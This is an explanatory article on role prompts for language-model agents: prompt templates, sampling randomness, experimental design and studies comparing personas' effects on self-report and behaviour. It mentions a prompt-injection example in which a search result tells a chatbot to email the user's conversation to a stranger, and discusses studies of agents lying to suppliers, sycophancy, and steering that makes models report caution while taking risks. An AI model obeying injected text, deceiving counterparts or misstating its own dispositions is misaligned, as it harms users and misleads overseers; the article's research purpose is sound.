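# Role prompts for language-model agents: how far a persona and a stated objective control behaviour

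## What a role prompt contains and what it is used for

A role prompt tells a large language model what part to play before it starts a task. It usually states who the model should be, what it should achieve and what it must not do. Companies write role prompts for customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and purchasing software, while social scientists use them to simulate people in towns and markets. Role prompts are written in ordinary prose, so anyone with access to one can quickly rewrite it, but experiments are needed to find out whether the model's behaviour then changes as intended.

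A language model takes a text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, then train it to follow instructions and act as a helpful, harmless assistant. A role prompt is therefore given to a model that already has tendencies from its training.

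A system prompt is the standing text that a model receives before any user message or task input, and a role prompt is a system prompt that assigns a role. The developer, or the company that deploys the model, normally writes it, and users normally never see it. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) rank the text a model receives from highest to lowest priority: the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's own earlier output, and tool results, such as those from a web search. In an example they borrow from Wallace and colleagues, a chatbot looks up a basketball score, and one search result contains an instruction to email the user's conversation to a stranger. The model should ignore the instruction because search results have the lowest priority. Developers train models to respect this ranking, but Neumann and colleagues also cite several studies in which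 models failed to follow their system prompts consistently.

Unlike a chatbot, which only answers, an agent takes actions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, which is computer code wrapped around the model. The harness sends the model the system prompt and the record of everything so far, extracts an action from the reply, carries it out (a search, a purchase, a message to another agent), adds the result to the record and calls the model again. A run is one complete execution under fixed settings. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness resends the role prompt each time along with the growing record, but the role's influence on the model's behaviour still tends to weaken in long runs.

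### One template, filled in

Role prompts range from a sentence to hundreds of lines. For experiments, it helps to divide them into six slots. The right-hand column below has an example for each slot, written for an invented bakery chain.

| Part | Template | Filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Role | You are the [post] of [organisation]. | You are the flour buyer of Hartmann's, a chain of six bakeries. |
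| Persona | You have [background]. You are [traits]. | You have bought grain for twenty years. You are cautious and you dislike haggling. |
| Objective | Your goal is to [raise or lower a quantity] over [period]. | Your goal is to spend as little as possible on flour over the next twelve months. |
| Constraints | You must [duty]. You must never [prohibition]. | You must keep two weeks' flour in store. You must never tell a supplier anything false. |
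| Scenario story | [Situation, other parties, latest events.] | A wet summer has spoiled part of the harvest. Two mills, Northgate and Oster, sell the grade you need. Each has asked what the other charges. |
| Allowed actions | Each week, reply with one of: [list]. | Each week, reply with one of: ask for a quote; make an offer; order; wait. You may add a message to the mill. |

The parts of this prompt conflict, as in many real prompts. Haggling would save money, but the persona dislikes it. The agent might get a discount from Northgate by lying about Oster's price, but a constraint forbids this. If the agent accepts Northgate's first quote, a reader of the log cannot tell whether it did so because of the persona or would have done so anyway.

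The role and persona slots overlap, since an occupation describes who the agent is. An experiment that swaps "flour buyer" for "retired judge" therefore changes the persona in the sense used here. The scenario story is separate from the choices. Hartmann's could become a hospital that buys saline from two manufacturers, with the same prices and the same four actions, and the decision would be the same. Van Duijn and colleagues use a coarser division for systems with several agents, where a role consists of a persona, an objective and an interaction protocol. The protocol, which sets who may do or send what and when, corresponds roughly to the last slot.

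### Workers and simulated people

The flour buyer could buy flour with a real budget, or it could be one of fifty simulated buyers in a study of how a bad harvest affects prices.

In the first case, the role is a means to an end. If the flour arrives on time and at a good price, and nobody lied, the owner of the bakeries has little reason to care whether the agent was "cautious". In a simulation, researchers are often studying the persona itself. If cautious and reckless buyers behave alike, the simulated market in effect contains fifty copies of one buyer, so its price curve means little.

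Both practices took their present form in 2023, and van Duijn and colleagues give the history. Among systems built to do work, the CAMEL framework gave two models complementary roles and let them solve a task, such as writing a program, by talking to each other without a human prompting each step. MetaGPT copied the division of labour in a software company. One agent acts as product manager and writes a requirements document, an architect turns it into a design, engineers write the code and a tester checks it. Designers of such teams hope that a narrow role with a fixed hand-over document will keep one agent's mistake from spreading to later agents.

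In simulation, a system called Generative Agents populated a small virtual town with 25 agents. Each had a persona and a growing record of its experiences, from which it periodically drew higher-level conclusions and made plans. After a user suggested a Valentine's Day party, agents passed on invitations and several turned up at the right time. Earlier simulations of societies, which date back decades, used agents that followed hand-coded rules and exchanged abstract signals. Language-model agents gossip and bargain in plain language, which makes the logs readable. Simulations have also grown larger, and OASIS, a social media simulator, supports up to a million agents.

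The two uses overlap. In AgentVerse, a system built for solving tasks, agents began to offer help to their peers and to conform when others criticised them, and occasionally they acted destructively, though none of this behaviour was written into their roles.

### How common role instructions are

Neumann and colleagues had collected 1,309 system prompts by July 2025. They coded 41 by hand, then used a clustering tool that runs on language models to extend the scheme to the whole collection. They ended with seven topics: role and identity, capabilities, communication style, safety and compliance, deployment, values, and response quality. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026), which draws on the survey, reports that role and identity instructions appear in over 90% of the prompts.

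That figure is based mostly on custom GPTs, the small single-purpose chatbots that users build on OpenAI's platform. Of the 1,309 prompts, 1,107 come from a single public repository of them. Companies had officially published only 32, and most of the rest were extracted by outsiders from commercial products or taken from open-source ones. The role category is also broad, covering both "act as a helpful assistant" and a twenty-year career in grain. The share of text about roles gives a better hint of how much effort goes into them. In the single-purpose prompts, over 40% of the sentence-level segments concern role and identity, compared with somewhat over 25% in prompts for general-purpose products. The survey has no separate topic for objectives, so it doesn't measure how many prompts contain anything like "spend as little as possible".

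A count of instructions also does not show that they work. Neumann and colleagues note that developers rarely report systematic tests of their system prompts and seem to adjust them ad hoc. Their example is xAI's chatbot, Grok. On 9 July 2025, xAI deleted an instruction from Grok's system prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if Grok could substantiate them. Three days later, xAI added a line that allowed much the same thing, and three days after that it changed the prompt again.

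### Chance: temperature and seeds

An agent can act differently in two runs with an identical prompt, because software usually draws each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the weights matter. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the flour buyer is choosing between "offer", "order" and "wait", which have scores of 2, 1 and 0. It picks "offer" 67% of the time at temperature 1, 87% at 0.5 and 51% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking the most likely token approaches 100%.

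*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) says that, at least in theory, a model run at temperature zero should give the same completion every time. In practice, *GYROval* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. They differed because of how the server grouped requests into batches for its graphics processors. With software that removes the effect of batching, all 1,000 completions were identical, though enforcing this kind of reproducibility reduces processing speed by roughly a third.

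A random seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, so the same seed should reproduce the same draws. In a simulation, it may also fix things outside the model, such as which agent moves first or how bad the harvest is. The guarantee is weak for hosted models, and OpenAI promises only "(mostly) consistent output" for a fixed seed. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises researchers to archive the raw outputs as well.

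Even a repeatable run at temperature zero can mislead. If a buyer agent's model puts 51% on "offer" and 49% on "order", the agent makes an offer every time at temperature zero. This looks like a firm disposition, but the model is almost evenly split. A small prompt edit that shifted two percentage points of probability from "offer" to "order" would reverse the agent's behaviour. *GYROval* relays a related statistical warning, citing a worked true/false example by Miller in which lowering the temperature from 1 to zero tripled the variance of the estimate, from 1/12 to 1/4. Many runs at a normal temperature, reported as a distribution, are usually more informative.

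### Stability and controllability

A role prompt's usefulness as a control depends on its stability and controllability. Stability is how little behaviour changes with things that should not affect it: the random seed, the length of the run, or the choice between equivalent wordings. Equivalent wordings can give different results. Controllability is how reliably a deliberate change to the prompt moves behaviour in the intended direction and by a predictable amount.

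A role prompt can be stable without controlling behaviour, or the reverse. Suppose the flour buyer opens with a low offer in 98 of 100 runs with different seeds, and does so 98 times again after the experimenter changes "you dislike haggling" to "you enjoy haggling". The prompt is very stable, but this change to the persona has no effect on how often the buyer opens low. Suppose that with a different model, the same change raises the rate of low offers from 30% to 70%, an effect of 40 percentage points. If "you do not care for haggling", a paraphrase of "you dislike haggling", gives 55%, the experimenter has some control but poor stability, and can't reliably predict the effect of another paraphrase.

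Those numbers are invented, but Sampedro Mazon and colleagues measured a real split of the first kind. They studied the direction that a role prompt produces in a model's internal activations, which they call a role vector. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, 30 repeated extractions of the same role gave nearly the same vector. At temperature 1, the average similarity was at least 0.907 for every role, where 1 means identical direction. Yet adding the vector while the model wrote, with no role prompt, raised the share of answers fully in role by at most 7.0 percentage points. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose vectors were about as stable, the gain reached 22.8 points. In these two models, then, the stability of a role vector is not evidence that it controls behaviour.

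### A game with known incentives

To see whether a role changes what an agent does, it helps to know which choices the situation alone would reward. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. The flour buyer could cooperate by paying in full or defect by disputing a correct invoice. The mill could cooperate by shipping the agreed grade or defect by shipping a cheaper one. Each cell gives the buyer's points first.

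| | Mill cooperates | Mill defects |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Buyer defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the mill cooperates, the buyer gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the mill defects, the buyer gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting therefore scores more whatever the mill does, and the same is true for the mill, so two players who each maximise their own points get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

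A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only one in this game, since a player who switches alone lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting alone.

If the game is repeated with a known last round, defection is still the equilibrium outcome, because nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn. If there is no known last round, cooperation can also be an equilibrium. Suppose that $w$ is the probability of another round, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Cooperating throughout earns a player $3/(1-w)$ on average, while defecting now earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, or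 $5 + w/(1-w)$ on average. Cooperation earns at least as much when $w \ge 1/2$, so this pair of strategies is then a Nash equilibrium too.

All of this assumes that the players want points. A language model has that aim only if something gives it one, usually the prompt's stated objective ("maximise your own score"), and training may have given it other tendencies. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study of 100-round games in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, both long since superseded, cooperated more than people typically do, while Llama 3 exploited its opponent unless the opponent always cooperated. A cooperative persona would therefore seem to work on Llama 2 even if it had no effect, unless the experimenter also ran the same game without it.

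## How to isolate the effect of one part of a prompt

Suppose Hartmann's flour buyer sometimes tells Northgate that Oster has quoted a lower price when Oster has not. The buyer's role prompt contains a persona ("you are a hard bargainer") and an objective ("maximise Hartmann's profit"). Either could be responsible, or neither. Finding out requires running the same purchase with and without each part, enough times to rule out chance.

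### One change, many runs

The experimenter first fixes everything except the part under test: the model version, the temperature, the harness, the scenario story, the allowed actions and the rest of the prompt. To catch stray edits, which would introduce a second change, *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) uses a hash of every prompt, a short fingerprint that changes if a single character does. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) kept the role description, company policies, documents and output format identical, and added or left out one paragraph telling the model to maximise profitability. It ran each combination of model and document 50 times with the paragraph and 50 times without it.

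Let $Y$ be the outcome of a run, for example 1 if the buyer lied and 0 if it didn't. The sensitivity of the outcome to the change is the absolute difference between the two means:

$$S = \left|\,\bar{Y}_{\text{changed}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{unchanged}}\,\right|$$

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. When they rewrote a persona in another format, GPT-5.2's cooperation rate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 98.2% to 23.0%, so $S$ was 75.2 percentage points.

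The absolute value does not show the direction of the change, which matters in a test of controllability but not in a test of stability. An estimate of $S$ is also almost never zero, even if the change has no effect. Two batches of 30 runs from the same prompt, with a true lying rate of 50%, differ by about 10 points on average. It therefore helps to compare the unchanged prompt with itself, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with two samples of one model. The same method includes positive controls, which are changes with a known effect. A test needs fixing if it detects a difference between identical prompts or misses the effect of a positive control.

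### Removing a part or replacing it

The simplest way to test part of a prompt is to delete it, which is called an ablation. But deleting the persona also shortens the prompt and shifts the position of everything after it. In one game in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), adding any of the tested personas reversed the model's choice. The experiment didn't compare the personas with meaningless text of the same length, so the reversal may have come from the added length rather than the personas' content. Replacing the persona with a few neutral sentences about the history of Hartmann's would be a better control than deleting it.

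Replacing "hard bargainer" with "easy-going" keeps the prompt about the same length, but it measures the difference between two personas rather than the effect of adding one. If both personas raised the lying rate by 10 points over no persona, the replacement would show no effect.

A common fault is to change two things at once. In So's experiment, the profit paragraph also included a statement that the model would be judged on not escalating routine matters, and either instruction could have made the model more lenient. A later experiment with nine objectives removed that statement. *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) similarly compares what a model discloses to a human and to an AI agent, but the prompt gave the AI agent, and not the human user, an ID code and a place in a workflow. An extra condition therefore gave a human engineer both.

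Changing only one part of a prompt can still affect how a model interprets the rest. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that language models reconstruct a whole scenario around an experimental change. For example, "Maximise profit" might suggest that bluffing is normal at Hartmann's. Stating the company's attitude to bluffing in both conditions would reduce this difference, though the prompt will always leave some background open.

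### Crossing two parts

To find out whether the effects of the persona and the objective depend on each other, the experimenter needs to test all four combinations, in a 2×2 factorial design. The lying rates below are invented.

| | No profit objective | Profit objective |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 20% | 27% |
| Hard-bargainer persona | 22% | 45% |

Without the persona, the objective adds 7 points. With it, the objective adds 23. The difference between those two effects is the interaction:

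$$(45 - 22) - (27 - 20) = 16 \text{ points}$$

The objective raises the rate by 15 points on average, but by 7 without the persona and 23 with it. Someone who added each part alone to an empty prompt would find 2 points for the persona and 7 for the objective, and would expect 29% with both instead of 45%. Deleting each part from the full prompt gives 18 points for the persona and 23 for the objective, which add up to 41, although the two parts together raise the rate by only 25. Both sets of numbers are correct, but a developer who had tested the persona only by itself would have thought it harmless.

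Experiments often leave out a condition needed to separate the effects of two parts of a prompt. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026), for example, compares a control, a persona, and a persona plus explicit directives. It has no directives-only condition, so readers can't tell whether the persona adds anything to the directives.

Experimenters usually leave cells out because a full grid takes too many runs. Switching each of the six slots in Hartmann's template on and off takes 64 combinations. A fractional design runs a chosen subset. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) studies four components with a core of eight combinations instead of 16, picked so that no component's average effect gets mixed up with an interaction between two others. However, the two-way interactions do get mixed up with one another. Other partial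 grids serve only to check robustness. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) covers 20 of 36 possible combinations and explicitly makes no claim about which component mattered.

### Paraphrases as a yardstick

Editing a prompt changes both its meaning and its wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the first is not by itself evidence of sensitivity to gender.

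Yang and colleagues therefore propose a baseline: an edit's effect counts as real only if it exceeds the effect of paraphrasing about as much text. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of changed answers to one triage question rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens altered by paraphrasing rose from 5% to 60%. When they applied this baseline to an earlier study of medical advice, using the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and none of those involved gender.

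Repeating the original prompt is not a substitute for comparing against paraphrases. In the same data, 14 of 24 comparisons showed more change than random sampling alone would produce, but 12 of those 14 showed no more change than paraphrasing did. Comparing against paraphrases can still detect strong effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the 8B model's answers. But a paraphrase written by a model can shift the meaning slightly and raise the baseline, so an edit that doesn't exceed it may still have a weak effect.

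The same comparison works for whole agents. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) scores simulated participants in two psychology studies. In one study, with DeepSeek V3.2, scores differed by up to 13.3 points across three wordings of the same agent design and by up to 24.4 points across four different designs. In the other study, with Mistral Nemo, a small model, the ranges were 2.4 and 3.2 points. The Mistral Nemo result is weak evidence that the design matters, because four random scores would spread about a fifth wider than three on average even if the design had no effect.

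Another common fault is using only one wording per condition. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) requires two independently written versions of each side of a comparison, and the predicted effect must appear in all four pairings. This prevents a pooled average from hiding a wording that reverses the result.

### How many runs

For a yes/no outcome with true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard formula for the number of runs per condition is

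$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The usual choices are a 5% significance level (a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none) and 80% power (an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists). The two $z$ values are then 1.96 and 0.84, and their sum squared is 7.85. For the objective without the persona, 20% against 27%, this gives

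$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.160 + 0.197)}{0.07^2} \approx 570$$

Detecting the 16-point interaction takes about 240 runs in each of the four cells, and detecting a 7-point interaction would take over 1,200 per cell. Both numbers are high because all four cells add noise to the estimate.

If the rates are near 50%, 30 runs per condition can reliably detect only differences of about 36 percentage points or more. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) reports a sample-size calculation made before data collection. It gave 138 trials for a standardised effect of 0.3, which is about 15 points near 50%, and the experimenters ran 144. The figure of 138 matches a test for a change in one direction only. A test for a change in either direction would need 175 per condition.

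Thirty runs go further when each one yields an average. A run of ten rounds produces a cooperation rate and not a single yes or no. If the rounds were independent, the standard deviation of that rate, for a player who cooperates half the time, would be 16 points instead of 50, and 30 runs per condition could detect a difference of 11 points. Rounds usually aren't independent, since one defection can provoke a string of others. If $\rho$ is the correlation between rounds of the same run, the variance of a run's average over $T$ rounds is

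$$\frac{p(1-p)}{T}\,\bigl[1 + (T-1)\rho\bigr]$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the detectable difference is 27 points, and with $\rho = 1$ it is back at 36. Averaging over separate tasks makes much smaller differences detectable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents using Qwen3-32B and two other open models ten times each on 500 software tasks. The success rate of the same agent typically had a standard deviation of around 1.5 points across runs. With that much variation, about nine runs per configuration are enough to detect a difference of 2 points.

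Because of the same correlation, the unit of analysis is the run, not the single message or move. Thirty ten-round games between two agents contain 600 moves but only 30 independent observations. Treating the moves as independent could make the standard error up to 4.5 times too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found a similar problem in a reading test where many questions shared a passage. The correct standard error was three times the naive one. Ye and colleagues analyse whole runs. They also use the same seeds in both conditions, which removes some of the noise if a seed affects both in the same way, for example by causing a bad harvest.

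Runs of the same wording also form a group, because they share any effect specific to that wording. Suppose the true lying rate varies across equally good wordings with a standard deviation of 5 points, both for the profit objective and for the neutral text that replaces it. With one wording per condition, the choice of wording alone adds a standard error of 7 points to the comparison, which is as large as the effect itself. More runs of the same wordings would not reduce this error, but using ten wordings per condition would reduce it to about 2 points. The 570 runs are therefore better divided into 57 runs of each of ten wordings.

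### Many models and many tests

An experiment on one model measures the effect only for that model. In So's test of eight models, the profit paragraph had essentially no effect on Claude Haiku 4.5's lenient judgments but shifted those of o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini by more than 15 points.

A mixed-effects regression combines several models without pretending that they are alike. For a yes/no outcome, with $x = 1$ if the objective is present and 0 otherwise, a simple version is

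$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,x + u_m$$

Here $u_m$ is a random effect that lets each model $m$ have its own starting rate. The objective's effect is $b$, usually reported as the odds ratio $e^b$. For example, going from 20% to 27% is an odds ratio of 1.48. With this kind of regression, So estimated an odds ratio of 1.72, with a 95% interval from 1.47 to 2.01.

That interval is probably too narrow for a claim about language models in general. The equation lets the starting rate differ between models but assumes the same effect, $b$, for all of them, whereas the effect differed between models in the results. Adding another random term, $v_m x$, would let the effect vary too. Another analysis in the paper, which adjusts for each model's level and for the dependence among its runs, gives an interval from 0.97 to 4.57. Eight models is also a small sample. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement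 Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats wordings as random draws but models as fixed, on the grounds that researchers choose their models deliberately and rarely want to generalise to all of them.

Researchers also report how much of the variation each factor accounts for. Eta squared is the factor's sum of squares divided by the total:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

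In the invented example, with equal numbers of runs per cell, the objective explains 2.8% of the variance between single runs, the persona 1.2% and their interaction 0.8%. The other 95% is chance. If the analyst first averages the runs in each cell, the chance variation almost disappears and the three shares rise to 58%, 26% and 16%, even though the prompt's effect is no stronger. The ratio between the factors stays the same, so it is safer to quote than the shares. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) average over repeated trials before comparing a task's story with the agent's persona, and their main result is such a ratio.

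Eta squared also depends on which variants the experimenter chose and what they measured. Ten nearly identical personas will explain little of the variance. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, ten prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle. Using a related breakdown of the variance, they found that the choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variation in the ideas' originality but only 4% of the variation in the number of ideas.

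With several models, parts and outcomes, the number of tests grows quickly. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.25%. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with that threshold, the next smallest with 5% divided by 19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Both corrections limit false alarms only among the tests they cover. Ye and colleagues apply Holm's method separately for each model, type of change and outcome, so it does not limit false alarms across the whole study. They also report the largest difference among several formats, which tends to overstate the typical difference.

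### What to measure, and who scores it

Many persona experiments use only a questionnaire, which measures what the model says about itself. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) compares four ways of writing a persona. The type with the most detail about the scenario matched people worst on attitude questions, with a score of 54.5, and best on behaviour, with 58.6. Its lead on behaviour was only 1.9 points, but a researcher who tested only attitudes would have discarded that type. The persona's wording can also overlap with the outcome being measured, a limitation that *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) acknowledges in its own personas. If the prompt says "you go along with others" and the test is whether the agent conforms, the persona is close to an instruction to conform.

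Logged actions such as "order" or "wait" need no interpretation. Whether a message to a mill contains a lie does, and researchers often give that job to another language model. To check such a judge, people label a random sample of the outputs without knowing which condition each came from. Raw agreement is misleading when one label is common, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

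where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If two raters each label 80% of messages honest, they will agree on 68% by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.69. So had two people label 100 outputs. On whether an output was lenient, the panel of three judge models had a kappa of 0.71 with one person and 0.81 with the other, while the two people had 0.68 with each other.

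Adding more judge models does not replace human labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine models made such similar mistakes on 1,000 language-inference questions that their votes were equivalent to about two independent ones. The choice of judge can also matter more than the wording of the prompt. In a safety test that Messing analysed, differences among three judges, including in how they scored particular items and prompts, accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score.

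Judging errors distort the estimated effect most when they differ between conditions. Suppose the buyer lies in 30% of runs with or without the profit objective. If the judge catches every lie when the objective is present but misses a fifth of them when it is absent, the experiment will report 30% against 24%, a false effect of 6 points. A judge might do this if it sees talk of profit in the buyer's reasoning. Scoring all 3,600 outputs again with the reasoning hidden barely changed the estimated effect, from 6.8 to 6.7 points. The human check provides weaker evidence on this point, because its 100 outputs are spread over three conditions, and about 33 in each is too few to reveal a modest difference in the judges' accuracy.

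## What a persona changes: self-description, accuracy and action

The persona of Hartmann's flour buyer could affect the agent in three ways. The agent might describe itself as cautious when asked. It might answer questions about flour more accurately, because its prompt says it has twenty years' experience in the grain trade. It might also buy differently from an agent with no persona, which is what the bakeries' owner would care about. In experiments, personas strongly change how models describe themselves but rarely make their answers more accurate. They sometimes change what agents do, but often not in the way the persona's writer would expect.

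### Saying and doing

Psychologists measure personality with questionnaires, which language models can also fill in. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the answers predict behaviour in 12 instruction-tuned models, ranging from Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B. Each model rated short statements about itself from 1 to 5. One questionnaire covered the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and another covered self-regulation, roughly the ability to control impulses and stick to goals.

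The models then did four tasks, which gave five measures of behaviour. In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earned points, and the first bad card took points away and ended the game. In a test of social bias, the model sorted words such as "peace" and "hostile" between two groups of people. It also answered factual questions and rated its confidence twice, which showed how overconfident and how consistent it was. To measure sycophancy, Han and colleagues counted how often the model switched its yes-or-no answer to a moral dilemma after a user favoured the opposite choice.

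Research on people predicts a direction for most pairs of trait and behaviour. For example, agreeable people tend to conform more, and people with strong self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. In the models, about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, only 52% went in the direction found in humans, close to the 50% expected by chance. Across all links, significant or not, Qwen3 235B matched the human direction 82% of the time and was the only model reliably better than chance.

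This test is hard to pass, though, because scores within one model could differ only through the temperature, random sampling or the choice between three bland system prompts, such as "You are a helpful assistant". Psychologists compare people who really differ from each other. Han and colleagues next tried personas, which create larger differences.

One agreeable persona read "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." To measure its effect, they fitted a regression that works backwards, from a model's scores to the probability that the persona was in the prompt. In its simplest form, with $x$ as the score in standard deviations, it is

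$$\log\frac{P(\text{persona})}{1-P(\text{persona})} = a + \beta x$$

Self-reported agreeableness on the questionnaire strongly predicted whether the persona was present. Its $\beta$ was 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of the persona by $e^{3.95}$, or about 52. Sycophancy, the model's readiness to give in to a user, barely predicted it. Its $\beta$ was 0.03 (p = 0.67), which multiplies the odds by only 1.03.

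The contrast is a little less clear than those two numbers suggest. The regression for self-reports included all six trait scores, while the one for behaviour included only one, so the coefficients aren't strictly comparable. Han and colleagues also phrased each persona in three ways. The coefficient for agreeableness stayed between 3.6 and 4.4, but the one for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32. The largest sycophancy coefficient was significant, though the effect was small, with an odds ratio of about 1.4. A self-regulation persona raised self-reported self-regulation under every phrasing but never had a significant effect on the card game. All of these regressions pool 12 models, so a persona that made some models more sycophantic and others less would appear to have no effect.

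The self-report effect also comes partly from wording that the personas share with the questionnaire. Some personas contained the word "cooperative", and the Big Five questionnaire includes the item "Likes to cooperate with others". A 5 on that item shows only that the model processed its prompt correctly.

### Are the questionnaires too general?

Even in people, broad traits predict specific acts badly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), Kocielnik, Han and colleagues tested whether a better questionnaire would make models look more coherent. They used 11 models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared the Big Five with a questionnaire based on the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an action mainly from a person's intention to do it. An item on a general trait might be "I see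 myself as someone who is cautious", while an item on intention is about flipping cards carefully in a particular game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

When a model filled in the specific questionnaire and did the task in the same conversation, its answers correlated with its behaviour at an average of 0.40 over the tasks on risk, sycophancy and honesty, close to the figure for humans. The best Big Five traits reached 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks. Three of the 88 correlations with Big Five traits were significant, and two of those were in the opposite direction to the one predicted. So the Big Five questionnaire was too general to predict these behaviours.

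However, when a model completes the questionnaire and then the task in the same conversation, its answers about itself are still in its context during the task. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the two in separate conversations.

| Behaviour | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation across separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
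| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The negative numbers for social bias mean that a model sorted words in a more stereotyped way under the conditions where it expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. Over all tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a reliably positive link across conversations. Qwen3 235B, which had looked coherent in the earlier work, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

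The collapse for sycophancy came from changes in behaviour. Models described themselves similarly in both set-ups (a correlation of 0.59), but their sycophancy in one was unrelated to their sycophancy in the other (−0.02). For Qwen3 235B this second correlation was −0.96, so the conditions under which it conformed most with the questionnaire in view were almost exactly those under which it conformed least without it. Kocielnik and colleagues explain this by priming. Each questionnaire described a policy, such as playing to avoid losses, and models tended to adopt the policy they had just rated, as if it were an instruction.

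With 30 varied personas, models' self-reports became more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But none of the nine models that lacked a reliable link between self-reports and behaviour gained one. For honesty, the correlation between the two fell from 0.53 to 0.38. The experiment measured this link, so the personas may still have changed behaviour in ways that the self-reports did not track.

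The gap between self-report and behaviour is therefore partly real and partly a result of asking general questions. Asking the flour buyer what it intends to tell Northgate would be more informative than asking whether it is honest. But a deployed buyer would not fill in a questionnaire just before each order, so the results from separate conversations are closer to its situation. In those results, most models' self-reports match their behaviour poorly.

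*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (October 2026) uses steering, which means adding a direction to a model's internal activations while it generates text. Because one might doubt that anything could affect prompts as different as a questionnaire and a card game equally, the experimenters applied the same direction at the same strength while a model answered questionnaires about risk and personality and while it played two gambling games. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B.

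A direction's effect depended on its source. Directions built from descriptions of a person, such as a thrill-seeker, changed self-reports clearly more than random directions did in 31 of 40 tests, but changed behaviour in none of 40. Directions built from the model's own earlier choices in a game changed behaviour in all 16 tests but had little effect on self-reports. Directions built from direct commands, such as "Flip as many cards as possible", often changed both, but about two thirds of their effect on behaviour disappeared when the experimenters removed surface cues, mainly ones related to large quantities.

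Combining a direction for self-reports with an opposing one for behaviour could also make a model report more caution while taking more risk, or the reverse. This worked in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

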